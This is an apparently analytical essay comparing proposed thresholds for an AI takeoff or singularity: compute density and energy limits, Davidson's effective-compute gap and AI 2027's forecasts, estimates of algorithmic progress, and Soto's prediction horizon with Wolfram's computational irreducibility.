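With H100s, 1 oklo on Earth would take about nine times Laughlin's 2014 estimate of the world's electricity consumption. At Landauer's limit, it would take slightly less power than the supercomputer Tianhe-2 used by itself.

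Running the whole solar system at Stross's threshold with H100s would take nearly twice the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At Landauer's limit, it would take less than two millionths of that output. Both authors defined their thresholds without mentioning energy, but whether anyone can reach them depends mostly on energy efficiency.

The conversion from FLOP to bit operations also affects these figures. In *connectome*, a post about the fruit fly's brain, Laughlin counts each low-precision FLOP as 32 bit operations instead of 100. On that basis, 1 oklo on Earth would take about 66 terawatts with H100s. For Stross's thresholds, the H100 figures would stay the same because they come directly from FLOP/s, but the figures at Landauer's limit would fall by two-thirds.

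### How fast efficiency is improving

Supercomputers became about 1,000 times more efficient over twenty years, doubling every two years, according to Laughlin's *Bit operations*, written after GPT-4's release. That is about the same rate as at the largest AI data centres. The fastest supercomputers have recently improved a little more slowly. El Capitan, the fastest in the June 2025 rankings, runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on about 30 megawatts. It is about 31 times as efficient as Tianhe-2 was twelve years earlier, a doubling every 2.4 years.

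Comparisons between individual chips can exaggerate the improvement in computation per joule. Laughlin's *reversible* lists Nvidia's B200 at 20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on one kilowatt, about seven times as many operations per joule as the H100. But the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes a quarter as many one-bit products as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so the B200 computes only about 1.8 times as many one-bit products per joule.

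*Energetics of the brain and AI*, from aleph.se, cites Koomey's law, under which the energy needed per operation halves every 1.57 years, and finds that this improvement had roughly offset the growth in computing capacity. Efficiency now improves more slowly than capacity grows. If the computing power of AI chips doubles every nine months and their efficiency every two years, their power consumption doubles about every 14 months.

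The AI chips of mid-2026 would draw about 21 gigawatts if they were as efficient as the H100. On these trends, AI chips would need about 1.6 terawatts to reach 1 oklo at the end of 2033. That is far less than the 21 terawatts in the table, but about 70% of world electricity consumption in Laughlin's 2014 estimate. Reaching 1 oklo by then therefore requires an enormous expansion of electricity generation as well as chip production.

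Electricity has so far been a small part of the cost of computing. Laughlin estimated that Meta's fleet of 600,000 H100 equivalents cost $8 billion a year in hardware and $0.5 billion in electricity. He noted that a B200 draws 40% more power than an H100 and concluded that electricity would overtake hardware in about eight years. The eight-year figure follows if the electricity bill rises 40% every year while hardware spending stays constant. But the 40% is the difference between two generations of chip, and if generations arrive two years apart, the same calculation gives sixteen years. Both figures also assume that the number of chips stays constant.

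### The point at which computing uses all the sunlight

In 2021, Laughlin, the astrophysicist Fred Adams, Darryl Seligman and Khaya Klanot proposed a threshold based on energy in their working paper, *On the Energetics of Large-Scale Computation using Astronomical Resources*. They predicted a crisis around 2120, when computing would need more power than the Earth receives from the Sun. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) puts the solar power reaching the Earth's surface at about 10¹⁷ watts and reports that artificial computing was using about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of it.

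Going from 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the sunlight to all of it takes a factor of five million, or about 22 doublings. If they take a century, power consumption doubles every four and a half years, growing about 17% a year. Murphy (2011), in *Galactic-scale energy*, considers 2.3% annual growth in all energy use. Even at that much slower rate, demand passes the solar energy available on land within centuries and the Sun's entire output within a millennium.

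Recent growth in AI has been faster still. The 21 gigawatts used by AI chips in mid-2026 is about the same share of the sunlight reaching Earth as the paper gave for all artificial computing in 2021. If the chips' power consumption doubles every 14 months, in about 27 years, in the early 2050s, it will equal the power of all that sunlight. Laughlin has also shortened his estimate, and *reversible* says that simple extrapolations put the date within decades. These dates aren't reliable forecasts, because they all extend a trend through more than twenty further doublings.

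The paper treats this threshold as a deadline for the singularity, because superhuman AI would have to appear and transform civilisation before energy ran short. This constraint is useful but loose. If H100s used all 10¹⁷ watts, they would provide 2.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, about 36,000 times the computation of all human brains combined, by Davidson's estimate. Energy would prevent a singularity only if superhuman AI needed far more computation than that, or if political and practical obstacles stopped growth much earlier.

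A civilisation could also build computers in space. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes the paper's proposal to make them from the dust that some ageing stars blow out. One such star could support up to 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations per second, in a cloud that works best at a radius of about 220 times the Earth–Sun distance. In *Grab all they can* (2021), Laughlin puts the total at around 10⁶² bit operations, ten million times what a planet covered in solar panels could perform in five billion years. The planet's figure is consistent with Landauer's limit, which at 300 kelvin allows about 5 × 10⁵⁴ erasures from 10¹⁷ watts over five billion years, roughly a ten-millionth of 10⁶².

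### Fractions of a physical maximum

A threshold defined as a fraction of a physical maximum would have no units, so it wouldn't depend on grams or seconds, but someone would still have to choose the fraction.

Lloyd's maximum doesn't suggest a threshold, and physics gives no reason to single out Laughlin's or Stross's. The maximum is 5.4 × 10⁴⁷ operations per second per gram. If each operation is a bit operation, Laughlin's threshold is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of the maximum and Stross's is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

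Full use of the Earth's sunlight is a less arbitrary threshold, because power consumption can't keep doubling beyond it without another source of energy. Smaller fractions are arbitrary, although the choice matters less when growth is fast. Going from 1% to 100% takes between six and seven doublings, which is about eight years at the recent rate for AI chips and thirty years at the rate implied by the 2021 paper.

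Reaching Landauer's limit would also be a definite event, but there is no particular reason to expect a takeoff to begin then. At the limit, irreversible computers could no longer become more efficient at a given temperature. The H100 is about 20 doublings in efficiency away, or 40 years at two years per doubling. Laughlin estimated around 50 years for supercomputers, a longer time mainly because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, which takes more energy per operation.

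The maximum also depends on temperature. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates a limit of 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ bits per second by assuming that computers use the Sun's entire output at the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. At 300 kelvin the limit would be about a hundred times lower, so Stross's threshold would be about a hundred times larger as a fraction of the limit. The colder design is also hard to build. A shell that radiated the Sun's output into space at 3 kelvin would need a radius of about half a light-year, so a signal would take about a year to cross it.

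The universe is still cooling, so the maximum may also depend on when the computing happens. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation could perform up to 10³⁰ times more computation by saving its resources until the universe is much colder. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes their thermodynamics. It treats negentropy (how far a system's entropy is below its maximum) as the basic resource, and argues that any incentive to wait would apply to every activity that uses negentropy, not just computing.

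Reversible computing creates a bigger problem for a threshold based on Landauer's limit. The Toffoli gate, Lloyd's example, takes three bits and returns three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs, so no information is lost. With suitable inputs, Toffoli gates can perform AND, NOT and every other logical operation. A computer made of these gates can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, so Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for each step, and the computer could do more operations per joule than the maximum calculated from that limit.

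Sandberg and colleagues point out that even a reversible computer would have to erase some information, because creating new memory and correcting errors require irreversible operations. The minimum energy for a calculation would then depend on how often errors occur and how much memory the computer clears, not on the number of operations. Operations per joule would have no fixed upper limit, so it would be meaningless to express a computer's efficiency as a fraction of the maximum.

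The Margolus–Levitin bound also applies to reversible computers, but it may not by itself limit the speed of computation. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes that Lloyd's calculation works if each logical operation connects two orthogonal states. Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) describes theoretical systems whose ratio of clock speed to energy grows without limit as the number of steps increases. The bound still holds for orthogonal states, but Jordan concludes that deriving an upper limit on computing speed also requires assumptions about how densely a system can store information and how fast it can send it.

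It is also unclear whether a useful computer can reach the bound. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a computer needs much more structure than a sequence of distinguishable states, though it gives a theorem that the maximum rate is achievable for universal computation. Lloyd's figure is therefore a poor basis for a threshold even if someone could justify a particular fraction of it.

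A threshold in watts doesn't have these problems, since the Earth receives about 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight however computers use it. But power is a poor measure of how much computation is taking place. All that sunlight would produce about 4,800 oklo with H100s and 6 × 10⁹ oklo at Landauer's limit, and reversible computers might exceed both.

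## Tom Davidson's threshold in effective compute

Operations per gram and operations per joule don't change when better software gets more capability out of the same computation. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) accounts for these gains by setting the threshold in effective compute. If one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten did with 2020 software, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms.

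### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

Takeoff in this model starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that relies on the brain, and the model weights each task by its economic value in 2020. At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if businesses used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% would be too low, because automating a single activity such as driving could be enough to reach it, and 50% would be too high, because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

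"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and working practices, and could make them within a year if they gave it priority. The definition therefore includes a period of calendar time. "Automate" also requires enough computers to run all the copies that would replace people, but in Davidson's simulations a shortage of computers rarely held automation back.

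The *effective FLOP gap* between the two points is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10⁴, and he considers anything from about 10 to about 10⁸ plausible. In his central scenario, 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms would be enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. If software became ten times as efficient, the two requirements would fall to 10³¹ and 10³⁵ physical FLOP, but the ratio would still be 10⁴. The ratio is therefore a more stable threshold than either level, provided that better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

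### The evidence for a factor of ten thousand

Davidson drew on several lines of evidence, all of which he considers weak.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | 10²⁷ effective FLOP wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks, and 10³⁶ would be enough for all | Under 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
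| Brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute | About 2 |
| Reorganising jobs | If automating part of a job is awkward, AI that can do so profitably may be close to doing the whole job | Smaller |
| Length of tasks | Some skills may require training on tasks that last months instead of seconds | Over 5 |

The brain figure is extrapolated from data in which a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. A brain ten times larger is 24 such steps away, far outside the range of the data, and Davidson himself calls the extrapolation heroic. He also makes an error in an upper bound he gives before the one in the table. If AI that can do everything needs 10³⁶ FLOP and someone has already completed a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the gap must be below 11.5 orders of magnitude, not the 7.5 he states.

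In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objects to how Davidson combined the evidence. The reviewer argues that the gap should run from the economically useful task that is easiest for AI to the one that is hardest. The compute that separates a weak Go program from a champion doesn't measure this, because both perform the same task. Brain size is relevant but gives only a lower bound, since some tasks may be far harder than others for AI in ways that they aren't for human brains. Davidson's observation that language models seem likely to solve some benchmarks about four orders of magnitude of compute earlier than others is also relevant, but it too gives only a lower bound.

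When several lines of evidence give lower bounds, the highest is the most informative, and averaging them gives too small a result. This criticism seems right, and it suggests a gap above 10⁴. The reviewer thought the gap could exceed 10⁸ if tasks that require learning by trial and error were even harder than the hardest language tasks. But the reviewer also expected takeoff to come sooner and go faster than Davidson did, because a new technique might suddenly close most of the gap. Effective compute represents such a technique only as a jump in software efficiency.

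### From distance to years

A gap turns into a duration once someone supplies a speed. Suppose that the physical compute in the largest training run grows by a factor of p each year and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of a. Effective compute then grows by a factor of pa, and a gap of G takes

T = log G / log(pa)

years to cross. The table uses fivefold annual growth in physical compute and three rates of algorithmic progress that recent estimates support.

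| Annual gain from algorithms | Gap of 10 | Gap of 10⁴ | Gap of 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.9 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 6 times | 0.7 years | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 60 times | 0.4 years | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

A twentyfold disagreement about algorithms changes the answer by a factor of about two, while the plausible range for the gap changes it by a factor of eight. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would therefore help less than better evidence about the gap.

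Davidson expected slower growth in 2023. He split effective compute in the largest training run into three parts,

software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

and estimated how fast each would grow once investors had recognised AI's potential. Software would double about every 2.2 years. FLOP per dollar would double every three years at first and then faster, as would-be chip designers received more money. World spending on AI chips would also double about every three years, and for a while the largest run would take a growing share of those chips. (He describes this share as tripling every year, but the continuous growth rate he gives, 72%, is only a doubling.) Together these make about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, falling to 0.4 when the share can rise no further. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude take eight years.

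This estimate leaves out the work that AI would do on its own improvement. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and the effective input to research rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With far more AIs than people working on the automated tasks, Davidson's model allows a factor of up to 1/(1 − x)³. The exponent depends on his guess about how much the remaining human tasks slow the automated ones. Automating half the tasks would raise research input by a factor of two to eight. In his model, each doubling of cumulative software research produces roughly 1.25 doublings in efficiency.

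A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Let s run from 0 to 1 across the gap while the automated share rises steadily from 20% to 100%, so that 1 − x = 0.8(1 − s). If progress is 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would be with people alone, a crossing that would have taken T₀ years takes

T = T₀ ∫₀¹ 0.8(1 − s) ds = 0.4 T₀.

The crossing is 2.5 times faster, the same factor Davidson reports from his full simulations. The match is partly luck, because this version leaves out diminishing returns and speeds up chip production as much as software.

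His full model includes bottlenecks that the eight-year estimate left out. These lengthen the crossing to 12 years, but automation shortens it to about five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions. The median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude, because large gaps don't fit with low requirements for full automation, and some runs made AI research easier to automate than other work. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with 10% of runs under 0.8 years and 10% over 12.5. After adjusting by judgement for sudden jumps and practical delays, Davidson kept a median of three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

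A larger gap makes takeoff longer, but it can also make it end sooner. If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a larger gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute, so it starts to help with research earlier.

The model ends with AI that matches human professionals. Davidson expected the step from there to AI far beyond human ability to take less than a year. At the start of that step, AI would already have increased the labour available for software research more than tenfold, and he thought the next doubling of software efficiency might take a month or less.

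### Years of human-only progress

Later work put more weight on this last stage, in which software improves without much new hardware. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* measures this stage in years of AI progress at the recent rate. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of such progress into less than one calendar year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

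A "year of progress" in this sense is an amount of effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve three- to sixfold, three years of progress are about 3.5 to 4.4 orders of magnitude, close to Davidson's best guess for the whole gap in 2023. Ten years are 12 to 15 orders of magnitude, and software may not have that much room to improve. To estimate the limit, Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could rise beyond the human brain's. He later agreed with critics that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulations.

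AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, measures the gap between milestones in human research time instead of effective compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next if they had no help from AI, a fixed number of colleagues and no increase in training compute. They then divide this time by a *progress multiplier*, the number of weeks of unaided software work needed to match one week with AI's help.

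The first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human at AI research, and artificial superintelligence is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

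| Step | Human-only years, with 80% interval | Multiplier at start and end | Months between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), after a 15% chance of zero | 5 and 25 | 4 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | 4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | 5 |

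If the multiplier grows exponentially with progress, from m₁ to m₂ over H human-only years, the step takes

H(1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

calendar years. This gives about 4.8 months for the first step, 3.6 for the second and 1.9 for the third. The first two are close to the published forecast. The third is well below it, probably because a simulation that allows for a million years of work has a later median than one calculation with the middle values. Altogether, about 118 years of human research fit into 13 months.

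One model measures the distance in effective compute and the other in human research. Converting either into calendar time requires an estimate of how fast progress would be. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold but overall progress only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and interpret the results. If faster coding were the only benefit, coding would have to take up about 80% of research time to produce a fivefold speedup. They also count other gains, such as more flexibility in deciding which experiments to run first.

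Human-only years also depend more directly on calendar time than effective compute does. A team twice as large, or one with twice as many chips for experiments, would complete a different amount of research in a year, so the unit has no fixed size until someone specifies the team and its equipment. The intervals show how hard human-only years are to estimate. Nobody has experience with a research problem that might take unaided humans two years or a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

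Both models have trouble with delays. The reviewer of Davidson's report pointed out that software progress can't accelerate without limit if every advance needs some minimum time before anyone can use it. Davidson accounted for these delays by assuming a slightly smaller gap, which shortens the crossing but doesn't stop the acceleration.

The calendar dates in AI 2027 assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier forecasts it replaced. In principle, the distances measured in human research could have stayed the same, because 19 years of human research are the same amount of work whenever they begin. The conversion to calendar time is less stable, because much of the delay came from smaller estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully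 automate coding.

### How fast algorithms improve

Measuring effective compute requires an estimate of software progress, and published estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three or four each year. Newer estimates tend to be higher.

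Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They describe a model's capability C by

C = k ln F + b,

where F is its training compute, k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), since models in one family share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and at the frontier b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

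Because k is inside an exponential, a small change in it has a large effect. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold annual gain, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. With statistical error included, their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Each family contributed only four models, so the slope used to convert capability into compute for the whole industry is based on twelve models from one company.

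*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate. MIRI took models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. For each level of capability, it fitted a line to estimate how quickly the compute needed fell. The median line showed a sixteenfold fall each year. An average weighted by judgement gave about sixtyfold, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The forecast for the following year was perhaps twentyfold.

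In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews such estimates and settles on about tenfold a year. He warns that the number could change from one day to the next. The last column of the table shows what each range implies for a gap of 10⁴, again assuming physical compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Annual gain | Range | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
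| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 times | 2 to 40 | 3.4 (1.7 to 4.0) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.7 (1.7 to 5.7) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.4 (1.7 to 4.0) |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.0 (1.3 to 4.0) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for *catch-up* progress, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Crossing Davidson's gap requires capabilities that no model has yet. Developers can catch up with much less compute through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation can't improve on the best existing model, and the usual figures for the small model leave out the compute used to train the large one. The sixtyfold rate is therefore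 likely to be too high for estimating the time needed to cross Davidson's gap, and the 1.6 years in the earlier table is likely to be too short.

The uncertainty also makes it hard to say where an AI system stands relative to the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, four years after the reference year of Davidson's model. In 2023, Davidson conservatively assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years, which makes this about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms. If efficiency instead grew threefold a year, the figure is 3 × 10²⁷. At sixfold it is 5 × 10²⁸, and at MIRI's sixtyfold it is 5 × 10³². The sixtyfold figure is above Davidson's requirement for AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, which Llama couldn't, but MIRI's rate describes only 2023 to 2025, so applying it back to 2020 overextends it. The estimates for this one well-documented model span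 more than six orders of magnitude, which is larger than the gap the unit is supposed to measure.

### Whether the gap keeps its size

A ratio of effective compute is independent of the reference year only if better software saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but a change in the training procedure and several smaller changes to the transformer saved the same proportion of compute at every scale.

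The reviewer of Davidson's report had raised the problem earlier, using another comparison of the two designs. In those data, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer rises as the transformer's compute to the power of 1.18. Increasing a transformer's training compute from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would then multiply its advantage by

(10¹²)^0.18 ≈ 150.

Three more changes of design like this one could add a factor of several million that a constant multiplier would miss.

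The size of the gap would also change. A ratio of 10⁴ for LSTMs corresponds to a ratio of 10^(4/1.18), or about 2,500, for transformers. A forecaster who uses effective compute therefore has to specify which algorithms the ratio refers to, as well as which year's FLOP the levels refer to. The difference from one change of design is modest compared with Davidson's range of 10 to 10⁸, but it could accumulate over several changes.

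The evidence comes from small experiments. Epoch AI's essay notes that Gundlach's group used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated by five orders of magnitude to 10²³, where the total saving since the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that saving came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test whether savings depend on scale, so they assumed that they don't.

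If scale matters this much, the feedback in Davidson's model is also weaker. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas would come from a few old ones that help more as training runs grow. Automated researchers would then struggle to speed up software without more chips. Ho considers a software-driven explosion less likely for this reason, though he doesn't rule it out. But better data might also explain much of the measured progress, and it isn't clear that improving data requires larger training runs.

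### Less compute, more capability

Capability can rise even when physical compute falls. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet on the scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, scores 2.65. With their average value of k, the difference equals a 28-fold increase in effective compute. The increase is 16-fold with their highest value of k and 106-fold with their lowest.

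Effective compute can account for this, but analysts can calculate the increase only by working backwards from test scores, because it isn't visible in the number of chips or the length of the training run. Davidson wanted to forecast capability from compute. When an analyst instead infers compute from capability, saying that AI has crossed an effective-compute threshold adds nothing to saying that it has reached a certain score.

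Companies also seldom publish the training compute of their closed models, and public data on post-training (the stage that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions) are especially scarce. Comparisons between individual models can therefore give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with an estimated fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

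Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimated that using more computation per answer could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and that including this effect in his model would bring full automation forward by about five years. His model left the effect out by default, which the reviewer considered a serious omission. Reasoning models, which use far more computation on each answer, have since strengthened the case for including it.

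Lawmakers face the same drift when they use training compute as a legal trigger. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold measures physical compute and does not adjust for better algorithms. A capability that required 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act came into force in August 2024 would have required about 10²⁴ two years later if algorithms improved threefold a year, and about 3 × 10²³ if they improved sixfold. Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, more models exceed the threshold, including ones well behind the frontier. The Act addresses this by letting the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and designate models that fall below it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Act's preamble also counts compute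 used to generate synthetic training data, which partly closes the loophole that distillation would otherwise open.

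## Martín Soto's prediction horizon counted in operations

Effective compute measures what AI can do, but not how well anyone could foresee the consequences, which was Vinge's original concern. Martín Soto, a graduate student in mathematical logic who works on AI safety, explained on LessWrong why denser computation should make the future harder to foresee. He then argued that the loss of foresight might not matter to someone who measures the future in operations instead of days.

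### A rock and a block of GPUs

Soto starts from the fact that a rock is much easier to predict than a block of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He says as much computation goes on in the rock at the level of quantum physics, and Lloyd's maximum is the same for a kilogram of either. But almost all of the rock's activity averages out before it affects anything visible, so a crude rule ("it will stay where it is") works very well. In the GPUs, engineers protect each small step from noise, and each step can influence the final result. To predict that result, an observer has to repeat the computation or find an approximation to it.

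One objection is that only a few bits of the block change, so a forecast of its overall state would still be nearly perfect. Soto replies that people can easily connect those bits to something larger. A single bit of output could decide whether a fund buys or sells a billion dollars of shares.

He then supposes that the singularity is the point at which computation per gram of matter, on Earth for instance, exceeds some threshold. Stross and Laughlin used the same quantity, but Soto doesn't propose a number for the threshold. The definition works only if it leaves out computation that averages away. Otherwise the rock and the GPUs would have the same computation per gram, and turning rock into a data centre wouldn't increase it.

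On this view, a rising density shortens the *prediction horizon*, how far ahead an observer can forecast to a stated accuracy. In Soto's illustration, an observer some time before the threshold can confidently predict some large-scale properties of the Earth for the next two months, but some time after it, the same observer can barely predict them for the next minute.

Soto doubts that this is bad in itself. Whether a change in human history takes a year or a minute makes little difference, he argues, unless some deadline such as the heat death of the universe makes speed valuable. Someone who wants to steer events needs to see far enough ahead in terms of changes. Suppose that this person can foresee what the world will do over its next X FLOP of thinking, by humans and machines together, and that X is the same before and after the threshold. The FLOP now go by faster, but the person can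 foresee as many of them as before. Anyone who was content with X has no new reason to worry, and anyone who thought X too small had a reason already. (An observer who doesn't speed up along with the machines is in a worse position, because their share of the world's thinking shrinks.)

### From operations to minutes

If the world performs R operations per second and an observer can foresee the next X of them, the horizon in clock time is

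H = X/R.

Two months is about 88,000 minutes, so with X fixed, R must rise about 88,000-fold, or a little over 16 doublings, for Soto's prediction horizon to fall from two months to one minute. At nine months per doubling, that would take about 12 years if machines already did all the thinking.

People still do most of the thinking, however. By Davidson's estimate of the brain's computing power, humanity provides 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 130 times as much as the AI chips of mid-2026. If the horizon today is two months, X is about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. In the table, X and the human contribution stay constant, the computing power of AI chips doubles every nine months, and everything those chips do counts as thinking.

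| Stage | Date | World's rate, FLOP/s | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chips | Mid-2026 | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 61 days |
| AI chips match human brains | Late 2031 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 31 days |
| AI chips reach 1 oklo on Earth | End of 2033 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 7 days |
| AI chips reach 50 oklo | Early 2038 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 4 hours |
| AI chips reach about 12,000 oklo | Early 2044 | 7.1 × 10²⁹ | 1 minute |

The first seven doublings of the chips together only halve the horizon. After that, almost every doubling halves it again. The last row is the least plausible, since it would require more than twice the computation that H100s could perform with all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

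The horizon shrinks smoothly, and the formula doesn't set a threshold at any particular rate. An observer who needs a week to organise a response to bad news would have too little time at about 1 oklo, while one who needs only four hours would have enough until 2038. The Earth's mass doesn't matter because the horizon depends on the total rate, not the density.

Dividing by R also assumes that the rate barely changes within the horizon, which is reasonable for two months but not for long forecasts. If X equaled ten years of thinking at today's rate, and the rate doubled every year, the world would do that much thinking in three years.

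### Irreducible systems, described coarsely

Soto's argument depends on computation being hard to predict without repeating it. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no substantially faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through them all. He thought that such processes were common in nature and that they explained why scientists struggle with complex systems.

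He studied them with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that all update at once. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a forecaster who doesn't need every cell could do better. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and used a function P to replace each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a new rule g that would predict the coarse cells exactly. If f is the original rule and a is the starting row, the requirement is

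P(fᴺᵗ(a)) = gᵗ(P(a)).

Running the original rule for Nt steps and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring the starting state and then running the new rule for t steps.

Rule 184 is a model of one-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. This produced a new automaton whose three states roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A forecaster can use it to follow the jams without tracking individual cars.

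Rule 146 is a harder case because it looks random, and altering three cells at the start can cause differences that spread without limit. But if each block of three cells is replaced by one cell, which is black only when all three are black, the coarse version follows rule 128. Under rule 128, a black region loses one cell from each end at every step. A forecaster can therefore calculate, without simulating either rule, that a coarse black region 100 cells wide disappears after 50 coarse steps.

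Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the search failed on the other 16 for a fundamental reason or because it ran out of computing power. In a later test, the chance of finding a coarse version rose towards certainty as the blocks got larger. They attribute this to the simplicity of the original rule. A short program can generate the entire, enormous table of what large blocks do, so the table has far more structure than a random one.

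These results are weaker evidence about irreducible systems than they sound. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110 has such a proof, and it can perform any computation that a computer can. The predictable coarse versions found for rule 110 only mark where certain patterns occur, such as white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the forecast is that it will be absent after the first step. The other forecasts are similarly correct but not very useful.

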